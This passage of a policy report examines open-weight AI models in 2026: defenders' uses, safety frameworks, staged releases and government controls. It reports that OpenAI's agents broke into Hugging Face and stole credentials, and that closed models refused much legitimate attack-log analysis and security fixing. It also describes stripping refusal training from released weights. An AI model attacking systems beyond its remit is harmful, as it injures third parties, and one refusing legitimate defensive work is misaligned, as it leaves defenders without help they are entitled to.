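Researchers outside the major AI companies need weights for some kinds of safety research. AISI says its Model Transparency team depends on them for part of its work, and Hossain and colleagues couldn't have compared defences against tampering without models they could modify. Kapoor and colleagues add that closed developers regularly retire models, which prevents other researchers from repeating earlier experiments. Safeguards can also hinder legitimate studies, such as simulations of how people behave online, which need to include abusive language. For some questions, such as where a model's biases come from, researchers also need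 the training data.

The attack on Hugging Face gave supporters of open weights their best-known example. OpenAI's agents got in through the system that processes datasets uploaded by users. They stole passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets, but saw no evidence of tampering with the public models.

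Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion through a monitoring system that uses AI to pick out suspicious activity. According to Fortune (2026), it then tried to analyse the log of the attackers' actions with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but they refused much of the work. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines so that no stolen credentials had to leave its systems, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

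Other defenders have reported the same problem. Krell, a security specialist, told SC Media that he still used Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), White House adviser David Sacks claimed that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on.

Marginal benefit, like marginal risk, depends on what would have happened without open weights. If Anthropic had already approved Hugging Face to use a less restricted version of a stronger closed model, Hugging Face might have done the same analysis with that. Much of GLM-5.2's advantage therefore came from closed-model safeguards that were too broad for this user. The privacy benefit is harder to match with a closed model, because the data normally has to go to the developer. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face understand the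 attack, not prevent it. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

### Mozilla's use of the preparation window

Mozilla's work on Firefox shows what defenders can do when they get a strong closed model before attackers have an open-weight equivalent. Anthropic began looking for flaws in the browser with Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026. In two weeks the model found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. The model was much worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to turn the vulnerabilities into working attacks and succeeded with two, in a test version of the browser without some of its usual protections.

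Mozilla fixed those flaws and built its own system for finding more. The model writes and runs a test that should trigger a suspected flaw, so engineers don't waste time on false alarms. Mozilla started with publicly available models and switched to Claude Mythos Preview when it got access. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the new model found 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, of which it rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

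Most of these bugs couldn't have compromised Firefox on their own, because an attacker usually has to combine several to get through its layers of protection. But Mozilla fixed them about four months before GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, so attackers using the open-weight model had fewer flaws to find. GLM-5.3 still found an unpublished flaw when Epoch AI tested it that autumn, so at least one had remained or appeared later.

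Few organisations could copy this effort. More than 100 people contributed code to it, and Mozilla already had the staff and software to check reports and release fixes quickly. A volunteer who maintains a small program could be overwhelmed by a similar list of bugs. Axios reports that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it started a programme in which maintainers of open-source software can have a GLM model scan their code. This offers some help, but someone still has to write, test and install the fixes.

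### Do open models favour defenders?

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't, and that the industry shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly. The Next Web reports both claims but gives no data on how long organisations take to install fixes, which would best test them.

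Some evidence supports each side. Mozilla can send a fix to hundreds of millions of Firefox users, which is the kind of multiplication Delangue has in mind. But Mozilla usually keeps bug details private for several months after a fix, because some users are slow to install it. The jyn.dev post argues that critical systems take even longer to update, because someone may have to visit the equipment or roll out the update gradually to avoid an outage.

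Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its fix by comparing the old and new versions of a program. According to Lawfare, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) has warned that AI is shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in attacks. GLM-5.3 needed 12 to 48 hours to develop each Firefox attack.

Suppose half of the remaining unpatched browsers install a fix every three days, and half of the remaining unpatched hospital systems do so every 60 days. These speeds are invented. The table shows how long the average machine is exposed after attackers have a working attack, depending on how long they take to develop it from the fix.

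| Machines | Attack takes 14 days to develop | Attack takes 2 days to develop |
|---|---|---|
| Browsers | 0.2 days of exposure | 2.7 days |
| Hospital systems | 74 days | 85 days |

Faster attacks add 11 days of exposure for the hospital systems and two to three for the browsers. But the hospital systems are exposed for more than two months even if the attackers are slow. Papadatos is right that hospitals would struggle to keep up, though in this example their main problem is slow patching, which closing off open-weight models wouldn't fix. Open release could still harm them by enabling more people to attack during that time.

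Delangue's claim is most convincing for software that one team can fix for everyone and update automatically. It would be more convincing generally if defenders used AI to install fixes as quickly as they now use it to find flaws. Mozilla's work is the strongest example so far of large-scale fixing, but it relied mostly on a closed model, so it supports giving AI to defenders more than it supports open release.

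Defence is even slower in biology than in software. A company can use an open-weight model to search its own code for flaws immediately, but protecting people against a virus can mean vaccinating a whole population. In a post for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. He thinks broad access to AI is at least as likely to help attackers as defenders.

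### Who should control the most capable models

Supporters also defend open weights for reasons largely unrelated to hacking or biology. Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and many other companies signed in July, argues that restrictions would leave critical technology under the control of a few providers. A fault or break-in at one of them could then affect everyone who depends on it. The letter accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but says prohibition is the wrong response.

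Kapoor and colleagues give another reason to worry about concentration. People who have a model's weights can set different rules for it, but the developer of a closed model alone decides what it may do, even for users in countries and professions the developer knows little about. Hugging Face ran into this in July, when another company's rules about hacking determined how it could investigate an attack on its own systems.

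Amodei agrees that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control, and he says Anthropic has never advocated banning them. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and would exempt less capable ones, including those from startups and universities. He also worries about concentrated power, but mainly in the hands of authoritarian governments, which can train dangerous models in secret whether or not anyone publishes weights.

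Open weights also spread power less widely than the letter suggests. Kapoor and colleagues expect them to increase competition among companies that build on AI models, but not among the few that supply chips and computing. Most people can run the largest models only on rented hardware, so they still depend on a large company. Several of the letter's signatories sell or rent out that hardware, and would gain from free models that increase demand for it. Anthropic, which didn't sign, sells access to closed models that compete with the free ones. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI signed even though they offer mostly closed models.

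The argument about power is stronger against restricting all highly capable models than against withholding one narrow ability. A developer that filters out knowledge of dangerous viruses can still publish a model that competes with closed ones in almost every business. Hacking skill is harder to separate from other programming skills, so restricting it would take more away from ordinary users and leave more power with the closed developers.

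## Do developers keep their safeguards when rivals release similar models openly?

Closed developers have so far shown little sign of dropping safeguards because of open-weight rivals, and in 2026 they restricted access to their strongest hacking models. But OpenAI and Anthropic have revised their safety frameworks, the published plans for handling dangerous capabilities, so that some commitments depend on what rivals do.

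### The pressure on a closed developer

Closed developers lose customers over safeguards mainly when the safeguards block legitimate work. Those customers have little choice but to stay while no other model can do the job, but they can leave once a comparable open-weight model exists, as Hugging Face did when it switched to GLM-5.2 for its investigation in July.

*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, from DeepLearning.AI, argues that restricting access to models makes open-weight models more attractive. It notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5.

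A safeguard also prevents less harm once a rival openly releases a similar model. Suppose a developer's classifiers stop 1,000 would-be hackers a year, and 700 of them can run or rent an open-weight model that is just as good. The classifiers now prevent misuse by only 300 people, but they block as many legitimate users as before. If the open-weight model is much weaker, the classifiers still keep the other 700 from using a better model.

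The case for relaxing a safeguard is therefore strongest for abilities that open-weight models already have. A developer that followed this logic would loosen its rules for those abilities and keep strict rules for abilities that only the newest closed models have.

Developers also have reasons to keep the older safeguards. People will blame a developer for harm done with its model even if the attacker could have used another. Use of a closed model also leaves records. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models would let ransomware gangs find and use flaws without leaving traces for the police. If a developer relaxed its refusals but kept its monitoring, some of those gangs might keep using its model, where investigators could see them, but the developer would be helping them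 until it caught them.

### What the safety frameworks allow

OpenAI's framework is called the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI updated it in April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said that before doing so it would

1. rigorously confirm that the risks had actually changed,
2. publicly acknowledge the adjustment,
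3. assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and
4. keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. It covers both closed and open-weight rivals, but its conditions are easier to meet when the rival's model is open-weight. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, OpenAI can plausibly argue that relaxing its own rules adds little risk. OpenAI would also need very few safeguards to stay more protective than the rival, because a private copy of an open-weight model may have none. OpenAI's promise to publicly acknowledge any such change is the stronger protection, since outsiders could then check its reasoning. It isn't clear whether OpenAI has ever used the clause.

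The original version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), stated that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. The policy defined levels of capability and the protections each level required, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. If Anthropic couldn't put the protections in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

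Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause by one company does little to reduce the danger if others continue, and it lets them take the lead. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The table of contents of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, outside review of those reports, and an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, kept the appendix.

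People disagree about how much changed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who had pushed for the revision writes that earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. On this account the pledge was never unconditional, though the employee accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it was. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some of them concluded that no laboratory's safety promises are worth much.

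Both sides can be partly right. A pledge with an escape clause still puts pressure on a company, because using the clause is embarrassing and requires an explanation. Now that the exception is part of the ordinary rule, Anthropic can keep training without appearing to break a pledge.

Open-weight developers can make similar allowances for their rivals. In their framework for open-weight releases, Tse and colleagues recommend adjusting the precautions to how a model compares with the closed frontier:

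| Open-weight model's capability | Recommended precautions |
|---|---|
| Above the best closed models | The most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring |
| Level with them | Standard tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below them | Simplified tests and self-regulation |

This saves effort on models that add little danger. But if closed models keep improving, an open-weight model with a fixed level of hacking skill will move down the table without becoming any safer. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this with separate "red lines", outcomes they consider unacceptable in any case, and recommend suspending the release of any model that crosses one.

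### Restricted access to the strongest hacking models

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners through Project Glasswing. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that the model's skill at building attacks was one of the main reasons for not releasing it generally. They were most concerned that it could turn separate flaws into parts of an attack and combine those parts into a complete attack.

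Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5 to the public with hacking safeguards and offered vetted organisations Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI also requires organisations to register before they can use its most capable hacking models.

Open-weight competition may even have encouraged these restrictions. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Stamos called Glasswing "really necessary" because he expected open-weight models to take about six months to catch up at finding software flaws. Platformer found that participants in the programme broadly agreed, and valued the head start it gave defenders on a capability that would soon be harder to contain. Kumari reports that they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software through the programme. By Z.ai's own unverified scores, GLM-5.3 took about four months to catch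 up at finding flaws.

Restricted access is also one of the cheaper safeguards for a developer to keep, because the vetted organisations are still customers and other people can buy the safer version. It may also have some commercial benefit, since critics have long accused AI companies of using warnings about their own products as marketing.

OpenAI tightened a different kind of safeguard, the controls on its own models during development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes work on stronger monitoring and containment during training. OpenAI gave two reasons for this work. Its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and early evidence indicated that its upcoming model Astra might reach the framework's "Critical" level for hacking. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 four days earlier, but neither reason concerned open-weight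 models. Controls on models in development are also only indirect evidence about the safeguards OpenAI's customers encounter.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights about two weeks later. It wanted time to finish its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Z.ai had trained the model to find software flaws, but according to the model card, its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later stages of training.

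In its launch statement on X, Z.ai promised to widen access "through a consistent and responsible process". According to Axios, the company also acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. It still defended publishing them, arguing that maintainers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed providers shouldn't control those tools.

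| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.ai announces the model; selected security partners get access in controlled settings |
| Before the weights came out | Subscribers and API customers use the model on Z.ai's servers |
| 25 August | Z.ai publishes the weights, three days before its own deadline |
| 2 September | People have downloaded GLM-5.3 94,403 times and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash 441,348 times |
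| 17 September | CAISI calls GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking |

During the delay, anyone could use the model by paying for a subscription, starting at $18 a month. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.ai had systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and limited the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Z.ai therefore had much the same control as a closed developer for eleven days.

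Once the weights came out on 25 August, the only safeguard on private copies was the model's refusal training. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests the released model refused more than 90% of harmful requests. After Anthropic's researchers modified the weights, refusals fell to about 3% and 2% on two of three test sets, while the model's general scientific ability stayed about the same. Several outside developers published modified versions within days of the launch.

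The delay helped defenders somewhat. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that on the day of the announcement, Z.ai opened a public register of 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects. But eleven days is a short time to fix and update software. At the invented patching speeds from the previous section (half of the remaining browsers every three days and half of the remaining hospital systems every 60 days), about 92% of the browsers but only 12% of the hospital systems would have been patched by 25 August, even if every fix had been ready on the first day.

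Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.3 wasn't unusually long either, since Moonshot took twelve days over Kimi K3.1 Pro. GLM-5.3 stood out because Z.ai explained the delay and used outside testers. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before. He saw it as a sign that risk management in China was becoming more sophisticated. Concordia later wrote its framework with Z.ai, so it isn't a detached observer.

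GLM-5.3-Flash seems to have been released with less caution than the full model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Flash's weights as already public while the full model's were still due. Before the weights were released, people had been using Flash on other companies' platforms under the name Ox Alpha, without knowing who made it. Flash is less than half the size of GLM-5.3, but Anthropic later used it to build a Chrome attack from known flaws for about $20. Delaying only the largest model does not restrict the smaller version, which more people can run.

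According to noze, the GLM-5.3 licence also requires a company that sells access to the model to pass a Z.ai security review if it and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion a year. This covers the largest cloud companies, which already have security teams and reputations to protect, but exempts the small hosts where a criminal is more likely to find loose controls. Flash has the ordinary MIT licence, with no such condition.

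### What developers publish about safety

Some safeguards were weak to begin with. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks, and The Next Web reports that Z.ai had published no safety framework for it and didn't answer journalists' questions. However, CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. It also seemed harder to hijack, that is, to trick into following an attacker's instructions while working for someone else.

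Closed developers publish more about safety than open-weight developers do. OpenAI's framework provides for reports on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and on how well its safeguards work. Anthropic's provides for risk reports and outside reviewers. Anthropic's change of policy attracted so much attention partly because these documents give critics something specific to check, whereas critics can't accuse a developer of breaking a promise to pause if it never made one.

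| Developer and model | What it has published about safety |
|---|---|
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | No safety framework |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Hacking scores, reasons for the delay and, three months later, a framework written with Concordia |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Results of filtering hacking data out of training |
| Meta, Muse Spark Open | Results of its extra safety training |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | A study of how dangerous the model became after deliberate retraining |

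OpenAI's entry, which covers an open-weight model, is the most thorough, so how much a developer publishes depends on the company as well as on whether it releases weights. OpenAI already had a framework and staff for this work when it released gpt-oss.

Z.ai's record improved between June and November, but important parts are still missing. The model card for GLM-5.3 gives scores on 16 benchmarks, three of them about hacking, with detailed notes on how Z.ai ran them. It has no results from safety tests, so outsiders can't tell what the extra safety work in August achieved. The November framework makes recommendations to developers in general, which is weaker than a promise about Z.ai's next model. The recommendations are also loose. For models with middling risk, the framework recommends a "restricted and/or staged release", which a developer could satisfy with a stage as short as GLM-5.3's.

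Some of the gap comes from a lack of methods. Tse and colleagues call the monitoring of open-weight models after release underdeveloped, and cite Meta's safety framework as an example of a developer acknowledging this. A company can't publish misuse figures it has no way to collect, but it can still publish the results of tests it ran before release. Z.ai's documentation is thinnest on those results.

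### Erosion or tightening?

Developers have weakened their written commitments but tightened access to their most capable hacking models. For hacking, the restrictions are better evidence of how developers behave under pressure, because they lose sales and annoy customers. The weaker commitments matter more for the future. Anthropic may never face a situation in which its old policy would have required a pause, but if it does, it is now freer to continue.

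Both changes are hard to attribute to open-weight models. OpenAI added its clause three months after DeepSeek released R1, so it may have had an open-weight rival in mind, but the clause applies to any frontier developer. Anthropic's revised rule depends on its lead over competitors, and its closest competitors, OpenAI and Google, would put the same pressure on it if no open-weight models existed. Both revisions also came before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 brought open-weight models close to the hacking skills of frontier models from spring 2026.

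The tightening could have other causes, including the US government's restrictions in June and the attack on Hugging Face in July. The models also became more dangerous, and safety frameworks call for stronger protections when that happens. A developer that adopts stricter rules for a stronger model might not keep them for a weaker one.

A fairer comparison would look at safeguards for the same level of capability. GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in August, so OpenAI and Anthropic could now argue that safeguards against hacking at that level prevent little harm. If they loosened those safeguards while keeping strict ones on their newest models, and said that open-weight releases were the reason, that would be good evidence that such releases erode safeguards. CAISI's September comparison can't show whether this is happening. Kumari notes that it included American models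 available only to vetted users, but the American frontier was about four months ahead of GLM-5.3, so those restrictions still limited access to abilities that no downloadable model had.

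## What can governments still enforce?

Governments have the most power over an open-weight model before its developer publishes the weights, mainly when the developer is in their own territory. After publication they can still regulate the companies that host the model or build on it, and prosecute people who commit crimes with it. They can do very little about a private copy they don't know exists.

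A government can restrict access to a closed model within hours. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that an American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched off both models worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Fable 5 came back on 1 July with extra safeguards. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order couldn't have cut off access to copies people had already downloaded.

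### Where a state can act

| Point of control | Domestic developer | Foreign developer | After copies have spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Require tests, reports or a licence | Restrict its access to chips | Too late for this model |
| At release | Delay or forbid publication, and fine violations | Fine it, if it has customers or assets in the country | Affects only later versions |
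| Download sites | Order local sites to remove the files | The same | Stops new downloads from those sites |
| Cloud companies | Make them check customers and monitor use | The same, or forbid them to serve its models | Reaches people who rent hardware, but not those who own it |
| Businesses that use the model | Require disclosure or security checks, or ban some uses | The same, since the business is local | Still works on businesses that regulators can inspect |
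| People who misuse it | Prosecute them | The same | Works if police can identify and arrest them |

Enforcement in the last three rows depends much less on where the model came from. A European regulator can inspect a European bank that uses a Moonshot model, even though it can't inspect Moonshot's offices in Beijing.

Cloud companies are a strong point of control because so many people use open-weight models through a host. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026, Chinese models handled roughly 61% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. Requiring hosts to run classifiers and check identities would restore much of the control that a closed developer has, at least over the hosts' customers. But it would push people who want to avoid the checks towards hosts in other countries or their own hardware. Chip controls can limit who builds a large private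 system, but they don't affect models that run on an ordinary computer.

Licence terms are weaker than any of these because the developer usually has to sue to enforce them. It's also unclear whether copyright protects weights, since a computer produces them during training. If it doesn't, someone who gets a copy from a third party may not be bound by the licence. Governments could require developers to include certain terms, such as a duty on large hosts to monitor for misuse, but this would work mainly on companies that already obey contracts.

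Businesses that use a model are easier to hold responsible. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, says that a company deploying a model must secure the whole system, whether the model is open or closed. Restricting businesses' use of open-weight models can be expensive, though. The same article reports that the European bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and Codex to Chinese open-weight models.

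A hacker breaks the same criminal laws with an open-weight model as with a closed one, but finding the hacker is difficult. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Prosecuting such a group may require evidence from many police forces, and perhaps an arrest in a country that doesn't cooperate. Criminal law is therefore weakest against foreign attackers, who may have nothing else to fear from the country they attack.

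### European Union

The EU's AI Act has some of the most detailed rules for open-weight models. Article 53 gives the provider of any general-purpose model four duties. It must

1. keep technical documentation for regulators,
2. give information to companies that build on the model,
3. have a policy for complying with copyright law, and
4. publish a summary of the training data.

A provider is exempt from the first two duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, architecture and usage information. This makes sense because much of the required information is then already public. The other two duties still apply because weights reveal little about training data or copyright.

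The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations (FLOP), though the provider can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also add models that took less compute to train but are as capable. Providers of models in this category must test them, including by deliberately attacking them, and assess and reduce their risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Publishing the weights doesn't fulfil any of these duties. According to the Act's preamble, measures to ensure compliance may be harder to apply after an open release.

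Some of these duties are poorly suited to open-weight models. Protecting a model from theft is pointless once anyone can download it, and a developer may never hear about an incident involving a private copy. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps companies comply with the Act, acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release. Özcan and colleagues note that the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model.

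Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Recalling an open-weight model wouldn't remove copies people had already downloaded.

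The Act also doesn't cover most people who modify a model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, they generally take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. O'Brien and colleagues reversed their own data filtering with about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, so someone who removes a model's safeguards would normally stay far below the limit. Imposing stricter duties on everyone to catch such people would burden thousands of harmless projects, and criminals who remove safeguards would probably ignore the requirements anyway.

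### United States

The US government relies mainly on voluntary testing of new models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine some models up to 30 days before release, if their developers agree. On 4 August the White House presented a testing framework to leading AI companies. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told the companies the framework wouldn't cover Chinese open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), drawing on American press reports, adds that the framework also left out American open-weight models, though the government might review them later if their capabilities jumped. Companies were to submit only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills.

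Leaving open-weight models out of the testing framework matters more for American models than for Chinese ones. CAISI can test a Chinese model without the developer's help once the weights are public, as it did with GLM-5.2, but it couldn't have made Z.ai wait for the results. The government could test an open-weight model from Meta or Amazon before publication, when a bad result could still change the decision to release it. Under a framework that tests only closed models, the government misses this chance, even though a mistake with a closed model is easier to correct.

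National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended a flexible approach, saying that formal regulation would harm the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours. He also said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. A commentary in Tech Policy Press calls banning open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels.

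US officials have spent much of the year debating whether to restrict Chinese models. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought the administration was certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, officials also considered banning American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models. They backed off for now after protests from Silicon Valley and turned to making American models more competitive.

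Zhou found that no Entity List action had followed by mid-October, though some restrictions on government purchases had. In November the administration was considering a milder measure, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times. American companies would have to say on their websites if they used Chinese AI. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers. Disclosure might embarrass such companies into switching, but it wouldn't show customers whether the model was safe, and criminals wouldn't disclose their use.

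State law goes further in some respects. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it and notify the state of serious safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law has no exemption for open weights, so it covers Meta or Amazon if they publish a model above the threshold, but it doesn't let California stop a release.

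New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Large developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Incident reports won't cover most private copies of an open-weight model, so the duty to publish the tests before release is more useful.

### China

China's main rules for AI services weren't designed for dangerous capabilities in open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues explain that the 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models but focus on content, intellectual property and users' rights. Graham Webster of Stanford told The Next Web that Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic hacking or biological misuse.

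This began to change on 16 October 2026, when China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that developers would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
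- it ranks in the world's top ten for overall performance, number of uses, safety or certain other measures

The second condition matters because Chinese developers often build models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, at about six calculations per token for each parameter in use. If the model used every parameter for each token, training would take about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, far above the Chinese and Californian thresholds. If it used only 50 billion, training would take about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly below even the EU's threshold, although the model would still have 2.8 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk points out that developers could also avoid the second condition by building a model with just under 2 trillion parameters.

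China's proposed export controls are much looser for open releases than they first appear. In an explanation reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry promises automatic licences for releasing AI technology as open source, so developers could export essentially as soon as they filed. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, and foreign customers could keep using restricted models through an API. But delivering a restricted model to run on a foreign customer's own machines would count as an export.

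The United States took nearly the opposite position in June, when it treated access to Anthropic's hosted models as an export. American officials wanted to control who used the models, while China's approach gives its government more control over who receives the weights.

The proposal is stricter about hacking. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists technologies that China would ban from export, including AI that generates malicious code and evades detection, if it meets specified thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or government systems. AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need a licence if it met certain conditions. The effect of these rules would depend largely on how officials classify general models. GLM-5.3 can find flaws and build attacks, but it can also write ordinary software, so a regulator could reasonably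 classify it by either its main purpose or its most dangerous skill.

The new controls were still only proposals in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), but a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies began on 16 October. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) notes that licensing model weights for use abroad requires registration, and that companies can't yet treat the promised exemptions as law. According to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, Chinese state media reported within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and foreign licensing, so registration didn't prevent those releases.

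Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, sees the proposal as a sign that Beijing could stop the flow of open models if it chose to. Meanwhile, companies have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights and that Tencent reduced its Hy4 model's hacking capabilities before releasing it.

It's hard to tell how much of this caution comes from the government. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro only a week after the proposal, so the proposal can't explain why Moonshot filtered hacking data out of two stages of training. But officials may have influenced developers earlier. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed reports in July that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about export controls. That month, President Xi Jinping also reaffirmed China's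 commitment to open-source AI.

### What could reach Kimi K3

Suppose Moonshot releases Kimi K3 from Beijing. A company in Paris then offers the model to customers, a company in California uses it internally, and a criminal elsewhere removes the safeguards from a private copy.

Moonshot would probably not qualify for the EU's open-source exemption, which doesn't cover models with systemic risk. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. If Kimi K3's training run was close to that size, the presumption would apply to it. Even if the model were below the threshold, Moonshot could lose the exemption because Kimi K3's licence has special terms for large hosting companies. The Commission's guidelines don't count a licence as free and open-source if some commercial users need a separate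 one.

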